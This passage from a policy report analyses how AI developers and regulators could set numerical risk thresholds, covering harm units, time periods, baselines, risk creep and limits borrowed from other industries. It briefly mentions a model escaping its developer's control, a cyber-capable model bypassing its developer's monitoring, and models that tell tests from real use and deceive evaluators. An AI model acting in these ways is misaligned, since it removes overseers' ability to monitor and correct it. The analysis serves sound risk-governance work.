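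A developer could answer the charge with a limit stated in words instead of a number, provided others could recognise the level it sets. Ziosi and colleagues cite GAMAB (from the French for "globally at least as good"), a principle from European transport regulation that requires new systems to introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. GAMAB is easier to apply to transport, where existing systems have a safety record, than to frontier AI.

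Anthropic's verbal ratings do not set such a level. The main claims about misalignment in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) include "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and "Expected harm from known misalignment is low".

Expert judgment is also becoming harder to apply to the capabilities themselves. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it needed assessments "more subjective than we would like" to rule out that a model had met the research threshold it then used. On 9 November, according to Zinner, it judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the current research threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. The two statements are compatible, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns Anthropic's expectations for future ones. But both depend on the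 company's own judgment about capabilities, before any assessment of how much risk those capabilities create.

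## Units, time periods and aggregation in a risk threshold

The hypothetical limit in the first section required that a model raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths by less than 1 in 10,000. Two careful analysts could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it met this limit. They might differ on whether to count an attack in which the model gave only minor help, or on whether to compare the model with a world without AI or with the models already on the market. A developer has to settle these points before choosing a number, because they determine whether 1 in 10,000 is strict or lax.

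### The unit of harm

Deaths are easy to count, and Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think developers and regulators may want to start with such harms while they develop measures for discrimination or disinformation. Economic damage is a better unit for cyberattacks, because most of them kill nobody. Campos and colleagues would vary the unit by type of risk, using economic damage for cyber risks and casualties for biological ones.

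Risk limits for different domains are hard to compare when they use different units. A developer that limits biological risk in deaths and cyber risk in dollars cannot tell which limit is stricter until it decides how many dollars of damage are as bad as one death. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends graded scales of severity for deaths and for property damage. The first step on the scale for deaths might cover up to 10 deaths and the next 11 to 100. Raman, Madkour and colleagues, who wrote the paper, also warn that people may accept different amounts of risk depending on whether analysts count lives lost or measure the quality of life.

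A developer can instead name an event, as Meta does in the threat scenarios of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. An earlier version of the framework listed widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud among the catastrophic outcomes to prevent, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

Events early in the chain, such as a terrorist group obtaining a biological weapon, are usually easier to forecast than deaths. But Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung point out that it is harder to set an acceptable probability for these events, because the developer also has to know how often they lead to harm. If one acquisition in ten led to an attack with more than 1,000 deaths, a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability of such an attack would correspond to a limit of 1 in 1,000 on the probability of an acquisition. If only one in a hundred did, the limit on acquisitions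 would be 1 in 100.

SaferAI's best-known example also uses a named event. Campos and colleagues suggest that, while severity remains hard to quantify, a developer could describe the harm in words and put a number only on its likelihood. For example, it could set a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. But "damage" could mean an hour without power in one town or a month without it in a whole country, and a 10% limit would be very different in the two cases, so the description of the event needs to include a minimum size.

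### Severity figures without a probability

Some developers and one legislature have published a number for severity but described likelihood in words. The figures below come from xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI wrote the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the EU.

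| Source | People | Money | Likelihood |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and non-trivial risk" |
| California Legislature, Senate Bill 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risk" |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material risks" |
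| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No figure |

OpenAI's two money figures differ by a factor of at least 200. The company says it uses the Preparedness Framework for the most serious risks and may define catastrophe differently there. It deliberately set the higher bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

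If each threshold treats its casualty and financial damage figures as equally bad, the thresholds also imply different dollar values per casualty. California's implies $20 million per person killed or seriously injured, xAI's implies $10 million per death, and OpenAI's higher threshold implies roughly $100 million per person. Nobody has defended any of these values, and the people who set the thresholds may never have calculated them.

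California's definition covers only harm from a single incident. If criminals used a model in 300 separate ransomware attacks that cost $10 million each, the total would be $3 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold. Raman and colleagues want thresholds to account for small harms that compound, as well as single catastrophes.

xAI attached its figure to individual requests from users. It focused its stronger safeguards on requests that posed a non-trivial risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A limit on each request does not limit the total. Suppose "non-trivial" meant 1 in 10 million. Ten thousand requests just below that line would together carry a risk of about 1 in 1,000.

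xAI has since dropped the figure. In December 2025, its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) replaced the company's own definition with California's, which uses 50 deaths or serious injuries. A California Assembly committee analysis shows that legislators had also considered 100 deaths before settling on that number. The June 2026 version of the framework gives no number of deaths or dollars, although xAI (2026) promises to estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk.

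The December version required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test before it could be deployed. This figure measures how well a safeguard works, though a reader could mistake it for the likelihood of harm.

A developer can use a severity figure alone to decide which harms to study, but it also needs a probability to decide whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's definition, an event with 5,000 deaths is severe whether its yearly chance is 1 in 10 or 1 in 10 million. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that none of the twelve developers it assessed had combined a severity figure with a probability.

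### Products, pairs and curves

A developer that has numbers for both probability and severity must still decide how to combine them. Campos and colleagues propose eventually expressing the limit as probability multiplied by severity, per unit of time. The result is an expected loss, which doesn't show how large the event would be. A 1 in 10,000 chance per year of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a million deaths both come to 0.1 expected deaths a year, so a developer that publishes only the product doesn't specify which of these risks it accepts.

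Multiplying probability by severity also makes a threshold hard to apply to the most extreme harms. A limit of 0.1 expected deaths a year would require the annual chance of an event that kills all eight billion people to stay below 1 in 80 billion. Nobody can estimate a probability that small, so one speculative scenario could decide whether a model passed.

SaferAI's own template is less than an X% chance of $Y million in damage per year, which avoids this problem by stating probability and damage separately. But a single pair of numbers limits the risk at only one level of severity. For example, a rule that the chance of more than 1,000 deaths must stay below 1 in 10,000 would still allow a nearly 1 in 10,000 chance of a million deaths.

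Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found that regulators in other industries more often set several pairs, at least for deaths. Plotted on a graph, the pairs form a frequency-severity curve, which engineers call an F/N curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows *F*, how often per year events with at least that many deaths occur. The developer's estimated risk has to lie below the limit at every point. Here are two possible limits that agree at 1,000 deaths:

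*F* = 0.1 / *N*  and  *F* = 100 / *N*²

| Deaths in one event | Yearly limit under 0.1 / *N* | Yearly limit under 100 / *N*² |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 billion |

The first curve holds frequency times deaths constant, but unlike the product alone, it sets a separate limit for each size of event. The second curve suits a society that regards one disaster with a million deaths as worse than a thousand disasters with a thousand deaths each. The second curve also involves very small probabilities again, which are hard to check.

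The vertical axis shows frequency, the expected number of events per year. For common events, this differs from the probability of at least one event. If serious cyberattacks happen independently at an average of two a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 86%. Increasing the average to ten a year raises that chance only to nearly 100%, so a limit on frequency works better for harms that recur.

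Raman and colleagues also raise the choice of whether a developer should compare the limit with its average risk estimate or with the upper end of its confidence interval. If a model's average estimate is 1 in 20,000 and the upper end is 1 in 2,000, the model would pass a limit of 1 in 10,000 if the developer used the average but fail if it used the upper end.

### The period

Aviation regulators set limits per flight-hour and nuclear regulators per reactor-year. The American aviation limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to one per 114,155 plane-years. A fleet with 10,000 aircraft in the air at any moment would fly a billion hours in about eleven years. A limit per unit of use lets total risk grow with use. The same would be true of a limit per conversation with an AI model, and usage of AI models has grown very fast.

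For AI, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest a period of twelve months, which fits the business cycle. They note that a group that gets help from a model this year may need several years to develop a biological weapon, in which case its attack would fall outside the period. A developer could include such attacks by counting all the harm that results from a year's use, whenever it occurs.

Models with published weights are harder to fit into a yearly limit. Raman and colleagues point out that a developer can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers but cannot effectively withdraw weights that people have already downloaded. A risk estimate for the first year after release leaves out later years, when people can still use the model, perhaps with better tools.

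A yearly limit also looks smaller than it is. If the chance of an event is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

SaferAI's illustrative risk of 10% a year compounds to about 65% over ten years. Keeping the ten-year risk to 10% would require a yearly limit of about 1%. A hypothetical limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would allow a risk of about 1 in 1,000 over a decade and 1 in 100 over a century.

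The 65% assumes that the risk is 10% each year and that the years are independent. Suppose instead that experts disagree about whether models can enable such damage at all, and that the 10% is the average of two equally likely possibilities, a yearly risk of zero and one of 20%. The ten-year chance is then about 45%. The risk still accumulates substantially, but the result of a calculation over many years depends heavily on whether the years are independent.

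### Territory and causation

American nuclear regulators consider the risk to individuals within one mile of a plant and to the population within 50 miles. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung think a limit for AI may have to cover the whole world, since developers sell their services globally and a cyberattack can reach any connected system. Raman and colleagues observe that a rich country may be able to afford damage to infrastructure that would be catastrophic elsewhere, so a worldwide limit set in dollars, such as $1 billion, gives poorer countries less protection.

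The developer must also decide which harms to attribute to the model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung start from the legal "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Because a widely used model makes a small difference to a vast number of events, they suggest that a threshold could cover only direct effects. It would then include harm to users and harm by criminals who use the model, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI. They also see a stronger case for a limit where a single event could cause large-scale harm and no downstream company can be held responsible.

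The California legislature's definition instead depends on whether the developer's activities "materially contribute" to the harm. A model could substantially help an attacker who would have been able to succeed without it. The model would then have contributed to the harm but would fail the but-for test.

In the invented biological example without safeguards, twenty groups each have a 0.3% chance of success, which gives 0.06 expected attacks a year in which the model helped. Of these, 0.02 would have happened anyway, so only 0.04 pass the but-for test. After a real attack, investigators might never learn whether it would have happened without the model. A developer can estimate the model's effect in advance across many attempts, but a court would find it much harder to determine its effect on a single attack.

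### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The 0.06 in that example is the total, or absolute, risk of a successful attack by these groups, and the 0.04 is the marginal risk. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung usually prefer a limit on marginal risk for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks. For a new danger, such as an AI system that escapes its developer's control, absolute and marginal risk are the same because there is no existing risk to subtract.

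They advise stating the increase in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A limit of "no more than 5% above the baseline" would therefore allow the most additional deaths from the dangers that already kill the most people.

The baseline is the most contentious choice in the limit. By mid-2025, developers had chosen different baselines, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic kept its fixed 2023 baseline, while Microsoft compared its models with the tools available at the time, including open-weight models. Meta asked whether a model enabled an outcome that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, did not. OpenAI also looks for "net new" outcomes, but it gives the tools of 2021 as an example baseline.

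Risk can build up quickly under a moving baseline, a process the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep". For example, if the yearly chance of a certain attack was 20 in 100,000 before AI, and each new model is allowed to add less than 10 in 100,000, two models could nearly double the risk.

| Model | Yearly chance of an attack | Increase over the previous model | Increase over the world before AI |
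| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 29 in 100,000 | 9, passes | 9, passes |
| Second | 38 in 100,000 | 9, passes | 18, fails |
| Third | 47 in 100,000 | 9, passes | 27, fails |

After three releases the risk has more than doubled, though every developer has kept within its limit. Raman and colleagues call the use of existing models as a baseline "a slippery slope" and think it could lead to exponential growth in risk. They worry most about a developer that justifies each open-weight release by comparing it with the previous one.

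A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum argues that it could handicap a careful developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards, and several developers have clauses that let them relax their own safeguards in that case. The Forum also points out that threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment becomes cheaper, biological attacks become easier, and a developer that compares today's risk with that of 2021 would attribute the whole increase to its model. A comparison with today's world without the AI models is better, since it avoids this problem and still prevents risk creep. However, the risk in that world is harder to estimate because nobody can observe it.

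Risk is also hard to attribute when rival models have the same abilities. Suppose three developers each offer a model that could give the twenty groups the same help, and together the models cause 0.04 extra attacks a year. Each model adds almost nothing compared with a world that has the other two, because the groups would switch to one of those. Compared with a world without AI, each could be responsible for the full 0.04, and the three figures add up to 0.12. Neither calculation gives the true total. One solution is to compare with a world without any such models and assign each attack to the developer whose model the attackers used, so that the three shares add up to 0.04.

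Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung also warn that if developers may include forecasts of their competitors' future models in the baseline, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

### How US regulators merged three limits on rocket launches

There is a precedent for adding risks together. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers to the public: falling debris, toxic releases and the blast wave from an explosion. The FAA's *Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries* (2016) replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined.

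The FAA's three old limits of 30 in a million add up to 90 in a million, so the new limit of 100 in a million raised the total risk allowed by about a ninth. Comparing 30 with 100 directly would make the increase look more than threefold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung cite the change to show that a limit on fewer scenarios must be stricter, since it covers a smaller part of the overall risk.

The merger changed which launches could go ahead. A launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and almost no risk from toxic substances or blast would have failed under the separate limits, because debris risk alone was capped at 30 in a million, but it passes under the merged limit. Similarly, an AI developer with one overall limit could accept more cyber risk if it reduced biological risk, and so put its effort where safeguards are cheapest. The people most exposed to cyberattacks might object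 to that trade.

The current rule, eCFR's *§ 450.101 Safety criteria*, limits the expected number of casualties from a single launch. Expected casualties from different hazards add up exactly, even when one explosion causes both the debris and the blast. But the rule does not cap the yearly total. Two hundred launches at the limit would mean 0.02 expected casualties a year, and four hundred would mean 0.04. An AI limit that applied to each model separately would also let the total rise with every release.

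### Dividing a limit among domains and developers

Campos and colleagues define a risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society is willing to accept from AI systems. In the absence of regulation, they also want each developer to set its own tolerance. A developer's tolerance is a different quantity from society's, and a developer that set its own equal to the societal total would leave none for other developers.

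Suppose society accepts a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 that AI causes a catastrophe with more than 1,000 deaths. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Splitting the accepted chance equally across these four risks and the twelve companies with safety frameworks gives 48 shares of 1 in 480,000, one for each risk at each company. If every company instead applied 1 in 10,000 to each of the four risks, the total could reach about 1 in 200 a year, or nearly 5% over a decade.

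SaferAI's 10% threshold has the same ambiguity. If it limits the whole industry's annual risk, risk at that limit compounds to 65% over ten years. If it limits each developer's annual risk, ten developers at the limit create a combined risk of 65% in a single year, assuming their risks are independent.

Giving every company an equal share of the allowed risk is simple but hard to defend, because a company with a hundred million users would get the same allowance as one with a hundred thousand. If twelve companies already held all the shares, there would be none left for a thirteenth. There is a case for separate limits for each domain, even though one overall limit is more flexible. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note that analysts have better data for some dangers than for others, and that different government departments may hold the relevant information. A regulator could combine the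 two by capping the total and setting a looser cap on each domain.

xAI's framework of June 2026 has this structure. The company says it will judge whether each systemic risk is acceptable and also whether the "overall systemic risk" is. Without numbers, though, nobody outside can check whether the parts fit within the whole.

Limits on individual models would be even harder to add up, because people use models together. Raman and colleagues cite research in which a group of open-source models outperformed single models that had extra training for the task. If an attacker uses one model to plan and another to write code, each may look safe by itself.

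### Correlated risks

A limit on the expected number of events can be divided into 48 shares that add up to the original limit. When the limit is a probability, the combined figure depends on whether the events tend to happen together.

If twelve developers each have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that attackers defeat their safeguards and cause a catastrophe, and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is about 12 in 10,000. Two in the same year would be extremely unlikely. If the developers instead all rely on the same kind of filter, and any trick that defeats one defeats them all, the chance of at least one catastrophe falls to 1 in 10,000, but all twelve would happen together. The expected number of catastrophes per year is the same in both cases.

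A limit on the probability of "at least one" would therefore favour the industry with the shared weakness, while a limit on expected deaths would treat the two industries as equal. Only a frequency-severity curve for the industry as a whole would show that the shared weakness makes the worst outcome much larger.

Risks are also correlated between domains. OpenAI warns in its Preparedness Framework that a model with strong cyber skills that could also act alone for long periods might bypass the company's monitoring and so compromise its ability to track and mitigate all other risks. The developer's estimates for the other domains assume that monitoring works, so one failure could make them all wrong. Checking each domain against its own limit would not reveal the problem.

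Developers can also share measurement errors, because they often use the same public tests of dangerous knowledge. If one of those tests underestimates what models can do, every developer that relies on it will underestimate the risk from its own models, and these errors will not cancel out when the estimates are added together. A regulator could respond by keeping part of the total permitted risk in reserve and dividing only the rest among developers.

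### The limit written out

With these choices made, the invented limit might read:

> In each calendar year, the expected number of biological attacks caused by the developer's models together must be below 1 in 480,000, counting attacks anywhere in the world that kill more than 1,000 people. An attack counts if the attackers used one of these models during that year, whenever the attack takes place, and if it would not have happened in a world without general-purpose AI. For attacks that kill more than a million people, the limit is 1 in 480 million.

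This version is 48 times stricter than the original for attacks that kill more than 1,000 people, although the risk society accepts from the whole industry is still 1 in 10,000. Unlike the original, it also covers the developer's older models and attacks that take years to prepare.

A developer could settle most of this wording by itself, but not the 1 in 480,000. That figure depends on how many other developers there are, what they agree to, and the 1 in 10,000 that they divide between them. The 1 in 10,000 so far has no justification.

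## How high the threshold should be

The invented limit of 1 in 10,000 a year for a biological attack with more than 1,000 deaths happens to be the same figure that the UK's Health and Safety Executive chose in 1991. That was the highest yearly chance it would tolerate of an event with at least 1,000 deaths, and it later made the limit ten times stricter. The Czech Republic's limit for hazardous facilities is a million times stricter than the 1991 British figure. Because limits in other industries differ so much, a developer that borrows one needs a reason for choosing it over the others.

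### IAPS's proposal of March 2024

IAPS recommended that Anthropic and other developers choose thresholds within the range of existing limits on "societal risk", the risk of single events that kill many people. Governments and industry bodies often set these limits lower than their limits on isolated deaths. IAPS took the range from a 2016 survey by Flamberg and colleagues. It interpreted Anthropic's definition of a catastrophe as starting at 1,000 deaths, and for events at least that large, the maximum tolerable risk in the survey ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion a year. The International Maritime Organization still uses the highest figure for some purposes. The lowest is the Czech limit, which may be unrealistically strict for many of the facilities it covers.

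Many standard-setters also name a "broadly acceptable" level, generally 100 times lower than the maximum. IAPS applied both limits to Anthropic's top two safety levels, ASL-3 and ASL-4.

| Safety level | Laxest yearly limit for 1,000 or more deaths | Strictest yearly limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 billion |
| ASL-3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

IAPS suggested "very tentatively" that a company choose one figure for ASL-4 and set the ASL-3 figure two orders of magnitude below it. The company would choose proportionally lower figures for events with 10,000, 100,000 or a million deaths, and separate figures for biological and cyber misuse. IAPS also wanted companies to use qualitative thresholds, because some risks may be too hard to estimate even subjectively.

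The figures apply to a model's risk before safeguards. If a company set ASL-4 at 1 in 10,000, any model that exceeded this risk without safeguards would count as ASL-4 and need that level's protections. In the industries the numbers come from, a limit normally applies to a plant running with its safety systems working. IAPS instead uses the numbers to decide when protections must start. It also wants companies to keep reducing risk until it falls below a target set in advance, but gives no figure for that target. A company could reuse the ASL-4 figure, though IAPS does not say it should.

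### How Anthropic's level compared

Anthropic's policy at the time contained a tentative ASL-4 threshold for misuse. A model would reach it when AI had become the primary source of national security risk in a major area, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. IAPS read this as requiring AI to create as much risk as all other sources in that area, and worked out what it would mean for biological weapons:

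1. In 2017, Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated that the yearly chance of a bioweapons disaster with more than 1,000 deaths, without AI, was above 1 in 100.
2. To match that, AI would have to add a risk of about 1 in 100 a year.
3. The laxest limit in the industry survey was 1 in 10,000 a year.

AI could create a risk of 1 in 100 before Anthropic's ASL-4 protections became necessary. That is about 100 times the highest risk tolerated elsewhere, 1 in 10,000, and 100 million times the Czech limit.

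The result depends heavily on the 2017 estimate. If the risk without AI were 1 in 1,000, the factor would be 10. IAPS considers this sensitivity a fault in Anthropic's threshold, since a company could pick whichever baseline suited it. If advances in biotechnology raised the non-AI risk to 10% a year, AI would have to add another 10% before ASL-4 applied. IAPS therefore prefers a threshold set at a fixed amount of risk above the baseline.

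A model just short of ASL-4 would still have had ASL-3 safeguards, which applied once a model posed a "significant increase" in misuse risk. The calculation shows that the ASL-4 trigger was lax by industrial standards, but it does not estimate the risk remaining after those safeguards. It also cannot be repeated for Anthropic's current policy, which replaced "primary source" with "significantly help" and did not quantify the new phrase.

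### Three ways to choose a level

Copying other industries is one of three methods that Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung found regulators using.

Some regulators have looked at revealed preferences, the risks that people accept in practice. British regulators considered common activities such as driving. American nuclear regulators compared nuclear power with coal, the competing way to generate electricity. This method is weaker for AI because people may be exposed to the risk without consenting to it. A driver gets the benefit of the journey and can choose not to make it, whereas someone who dies in a biological attack may never have used the model that helped the attackers.

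Most regulators appear to have copied limits from other industries or countries. This has produced wide agreement on the risk to any one person, which many of them cap at 1 in a million a year. They agree far less about disasters, as these limits for an event with 1,000 deaths show:

| Source of the limit | Unacceptable above, per year | Acceptable below, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK Health and Safety Commission, transport of dangerous substances | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million |
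| Swiss Federal Office for the Environment, fixed installations and tunnels | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100 billion |
| Dutch nuclear regulator | 1 in 1 billion | No figure cited |

The Dutch figure comes from a formula that allows a yearly probability of 10^-5 / *N*² for an accident that kills 10 × *N* people. For 1,000 deaths, *N* is 100, so the limit is 10^-9 per year.

Maritime regulators are among the few that have done a systematic cost-benefit analysis. To decide how much benefit society needs to outweigh the risk of one death, they looked to aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They measured benefit by company revenue, took the ratio of revenue to deaths in aviation, and applied the same ratio to shipping.

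As an invented example, if airlines earned $500 billion a year and 100 people a year died in crashes, the ratio would be one death per $5 billion. An AI company with $50 billion in annual revenue would then be allowed ten expected deaths a year. If all of that risk came from a single kind of disaster that would kill 1,000 people, the limit would be 1 in 100 a year, which is 100 times laxer than the laxest limit in IAPS's range. The allowance would also grow with the company's sales. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung raise the opposite worry, that revenue leaves out many of AI's benefits, such as fundamental scientific advances. Despite these problems, they think cost-benefit analysis may be necessary, because there may be no other industry with comparable benefits.

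### Whether borrowed numbers transfer to AI

GovAI's doubt about copying risk limits from other industries is that AI's benefits may be much larger than those of a chemical plant. If so, society might reasonably accept more risk from AI, and a copied limit would be too strict. There are other doubts about copying, and not all of them suggest that the limit would be too strict.

Risk limits from other industries are easy to misapply because they may measure a different harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite a British nuclear limit under which a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. The figure at the lax end of IAPS's range is the same, but it applies to the deaths of at least 1,000 people, while the British limit applies to the death of a member of the public.

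Many industrial limits also apply to a single site. Suppose a country has 1,000 hazardous sites and allows each a 1 in 1 billion yearly chance of a disaster. Together they may create a yearly risk of 1 in 1 million. If the country accepted the same total from twelve AI developers, each could have a 1 in 12 million chance, about 80 times the limit for a single site. A threshold borrowed from industry therefore depends on whether a developer is compared to one site or a whole industry, which is a matter of judgment.

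The threshold also depends on the worst possible outcome. A tunnel accident can kill only a limited number of people, but some AI researchers take seriously the possibility that AI could kill everyone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, a 2026 paper on safety cases, points out that in a conventional risk assessment, even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe would make the severity "appear to be infinite". No probability above zero would then be low enough. Counting only people alive today keeps the severity finite, but the limits are still impractical. The Dutch formula would limit an event that kills a million people to a yearly probability of 1 in a quadrillion, and nobody could show that an AI model met that limit.

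Finally, most of these limits are for accidents, such as valve failures, and engineers can test how often those happen. People who misuse AI look for ways around safety systems, so past failure rates are a poorer guide to future risk.

Risk limits borrowed from other fields are still useful as a check. A developer willing to accept a 1 in 100 yearly chance of 1,000 deaths would be accepting far more risk than regulators usually allow, and should explain why to the public. But these limits cannot determine the threshold, because they span a factor of a million and choosing a point within that range depends on value judgments.

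### Benefits, mitigation costs and uncertainty

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung identify three such judgments. The main one is how to weigh harms against benefits. Suppose a model would save 500 lives a year through medical research but also create a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives a year, so a simple cost-benefit analysis favours release. A limit of 1 in 10,000 for events with more than 1,000 deaths would forbid release. Neither approach takes into account that the people saved and the people killed would be different people.

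Raman and colleagues reject this kind of trade for intolerable risks, which they call "absolute", and would let regulators weigh benefits only at lower levels of risk. GovAI's researchers agree in part. They note that, under common guidance, a company that exceeds a limit on unacceptable risk cannot use the benefits as a justification, but they think whoever sets the limit should always consider benefits. The GovAI position is easier to apply to probabilities, because even someone who regards a disaster as intolerable has to decide what chance of it is small enough, and that is hard to do without considering what people gain by running the risk.

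A regulator can also set a laxer limit where reducing risk is expensive. Alternatively, it can set an upper limit without considering cost and consider cost only for risks below that limit, as British regulators do in their two-limit system.

The remaining question is how to treat uncertainty, since a strict limit will sometimes block a safe model and a lax one will sometimes let a dangerous model through. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung recommend a larger margin of safety for harms that are more serious and harder to reverse. The Dutch formula, for example, becomes much stricter as the number of deaths rises.

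### Berkeley's recommendations

In early 2025, Raman and colleagues recommended thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including discrimination and socioeconomic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. They stated most of these thresholds in words and did not propose a maximum probability of catastrophe. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is "substantially more useful" for malicious use than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. The threshold for socioeconomic disruption is crossed if a system could displace so many jobs, without adequate remedies, that large groups fall into poverty with no means to subsist.

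Their main advice about height is to set the threshold at a "substantial" increase in risk, rather than wait for a "severe" one. They want this margin because tests can miss capabilities and users can get around safeguards. For the same reason, they would ignore safeguards when applying some thresholds. They are especially cautious about models with published weights. But they would not forbid every detectable increase, since that would punish developers for running sensitive tests.

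Raman and colleagues illustrate "substantial" for weapons with three alternative tests, depending on how the evaluators score a model. A model fails if, at any relevant stage of an attack, it does one of the following:

- raises the attackers' chance of success by at least 25 percentage points;
- raises the accuracy, completeness or another key quality of their plans by at least 25 points on a 100-point scale;
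- brings a non-expert halfway to expert performance, provided the gain is at least 10 points.

The 25-point limit roughly matches a warning line that Anthropic used in its own tests. Anthropic's red line was higher, at the point where a non-expert reached expert level. Berkeley thus drew its numbers from a developer's practice, but set its limit at about the level Anthropic treated as a warning.

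These are capability thresholds, so the same score can correspond to very different levels of risk. In the invented biological example, 20 groups a year each have a 0.1% chance of success without the model. If the model raises their chance of getting through one stage from 25% to 45% and changes nothing else, their overall chance rises to 0.18%. That means 0.016 extra attacks a year, or about 1 in 60, which is 160 times the invented limit of 1 in 10,000. Yet a gain of 20 points passes Berkeley's first test, while a gain of 30 points would fail it even if no groups were willing to attack.

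Raman and colleagues also propose a number for deception. They would treat a model as an intolerable risk if it could tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time and there was no strong evidence that it was aligned. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They are less confident in this figure than in their general rule against models that persistently deceive evaluators, and they suggest that regulators rely mainly on the rule.

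### Numerical proposals in 2026

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) wanted a common minimum standard for all developers. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, they compared the expected yearly damage from AI-enabled cybercrime with $1 billion, the damage figure in California's and New York's legal definitions of catastrophic risk.

They started from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world about $500 billion a year, within a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They then divided this among types of attack and estimated how much Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, would add if anyone could use it online. Their central estimate was $67.9 billion a year. To keep the added cost below $1 billion a year, safeguards would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

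The authors chose most of the inputs themselves and call them illustrative. They are most confident that the extra damage from public access exceeds $1 billion, which holds across the whole range of values for existing cybercrime. It also holds if defenders use AI to cancel out all the extra damage from common attacks such as phishing, because about $18 billion in extra damage from other attacks remains.

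The $1 billion figure is harder to defend as a limit. The laws use it to define a catastrophe from a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. They acknowledge the mismatch and treat the figure as an order of magnitude. The laws also don't set $1 billion of expected damage a year as an acceptable level. Used the same way, the laws' figure of 50 deaths would allow a developer to create a 1 in 20 yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people, which is 500 times the laxest limit in IAPS's range.

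Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to defend any numerical threshold for biological risk. Even for cyber risk, the minimum standard they propose is a capability threshold that does not depend on the dollar calculation. It would require stronger safeguards once a model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network at a rate distinguishable from zero. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six. Anterola and colleagues justify this threshold on the grounds that no model before 2026 had completed the attack.

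Other work from 2026 does not specify a level. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a "risk budget" for the components of an AI system, such as its data and hardware, but each field of use would have to supply the acceptable amounts. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a government caps the risk from each company. The cap lowers the chance of catastrophe during a rapid advance in AI from 75% to about 40%. Both percentages describe the scenario and are not proposed as acceptable levels of risk.

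### What experts said in the 2024 survey

Researchers from GovAI, the OECD and Oxford asked experts in September and October 2024 how to choose a level (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*). They invited 268 members of the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 other AI researchers, and 166 of the 379 took part. Of those who gave their sector, between a fifth and about a quarter came from each of academia, government, business and civil society. Almost a third of those who gave their country lived in the United States.

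Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). About 130 answered the questions on how to justify a threshold.

| Basis for a risk threshold | Average agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Limits from other industries, adapted to AI | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Revealed preferences | −0.02 |

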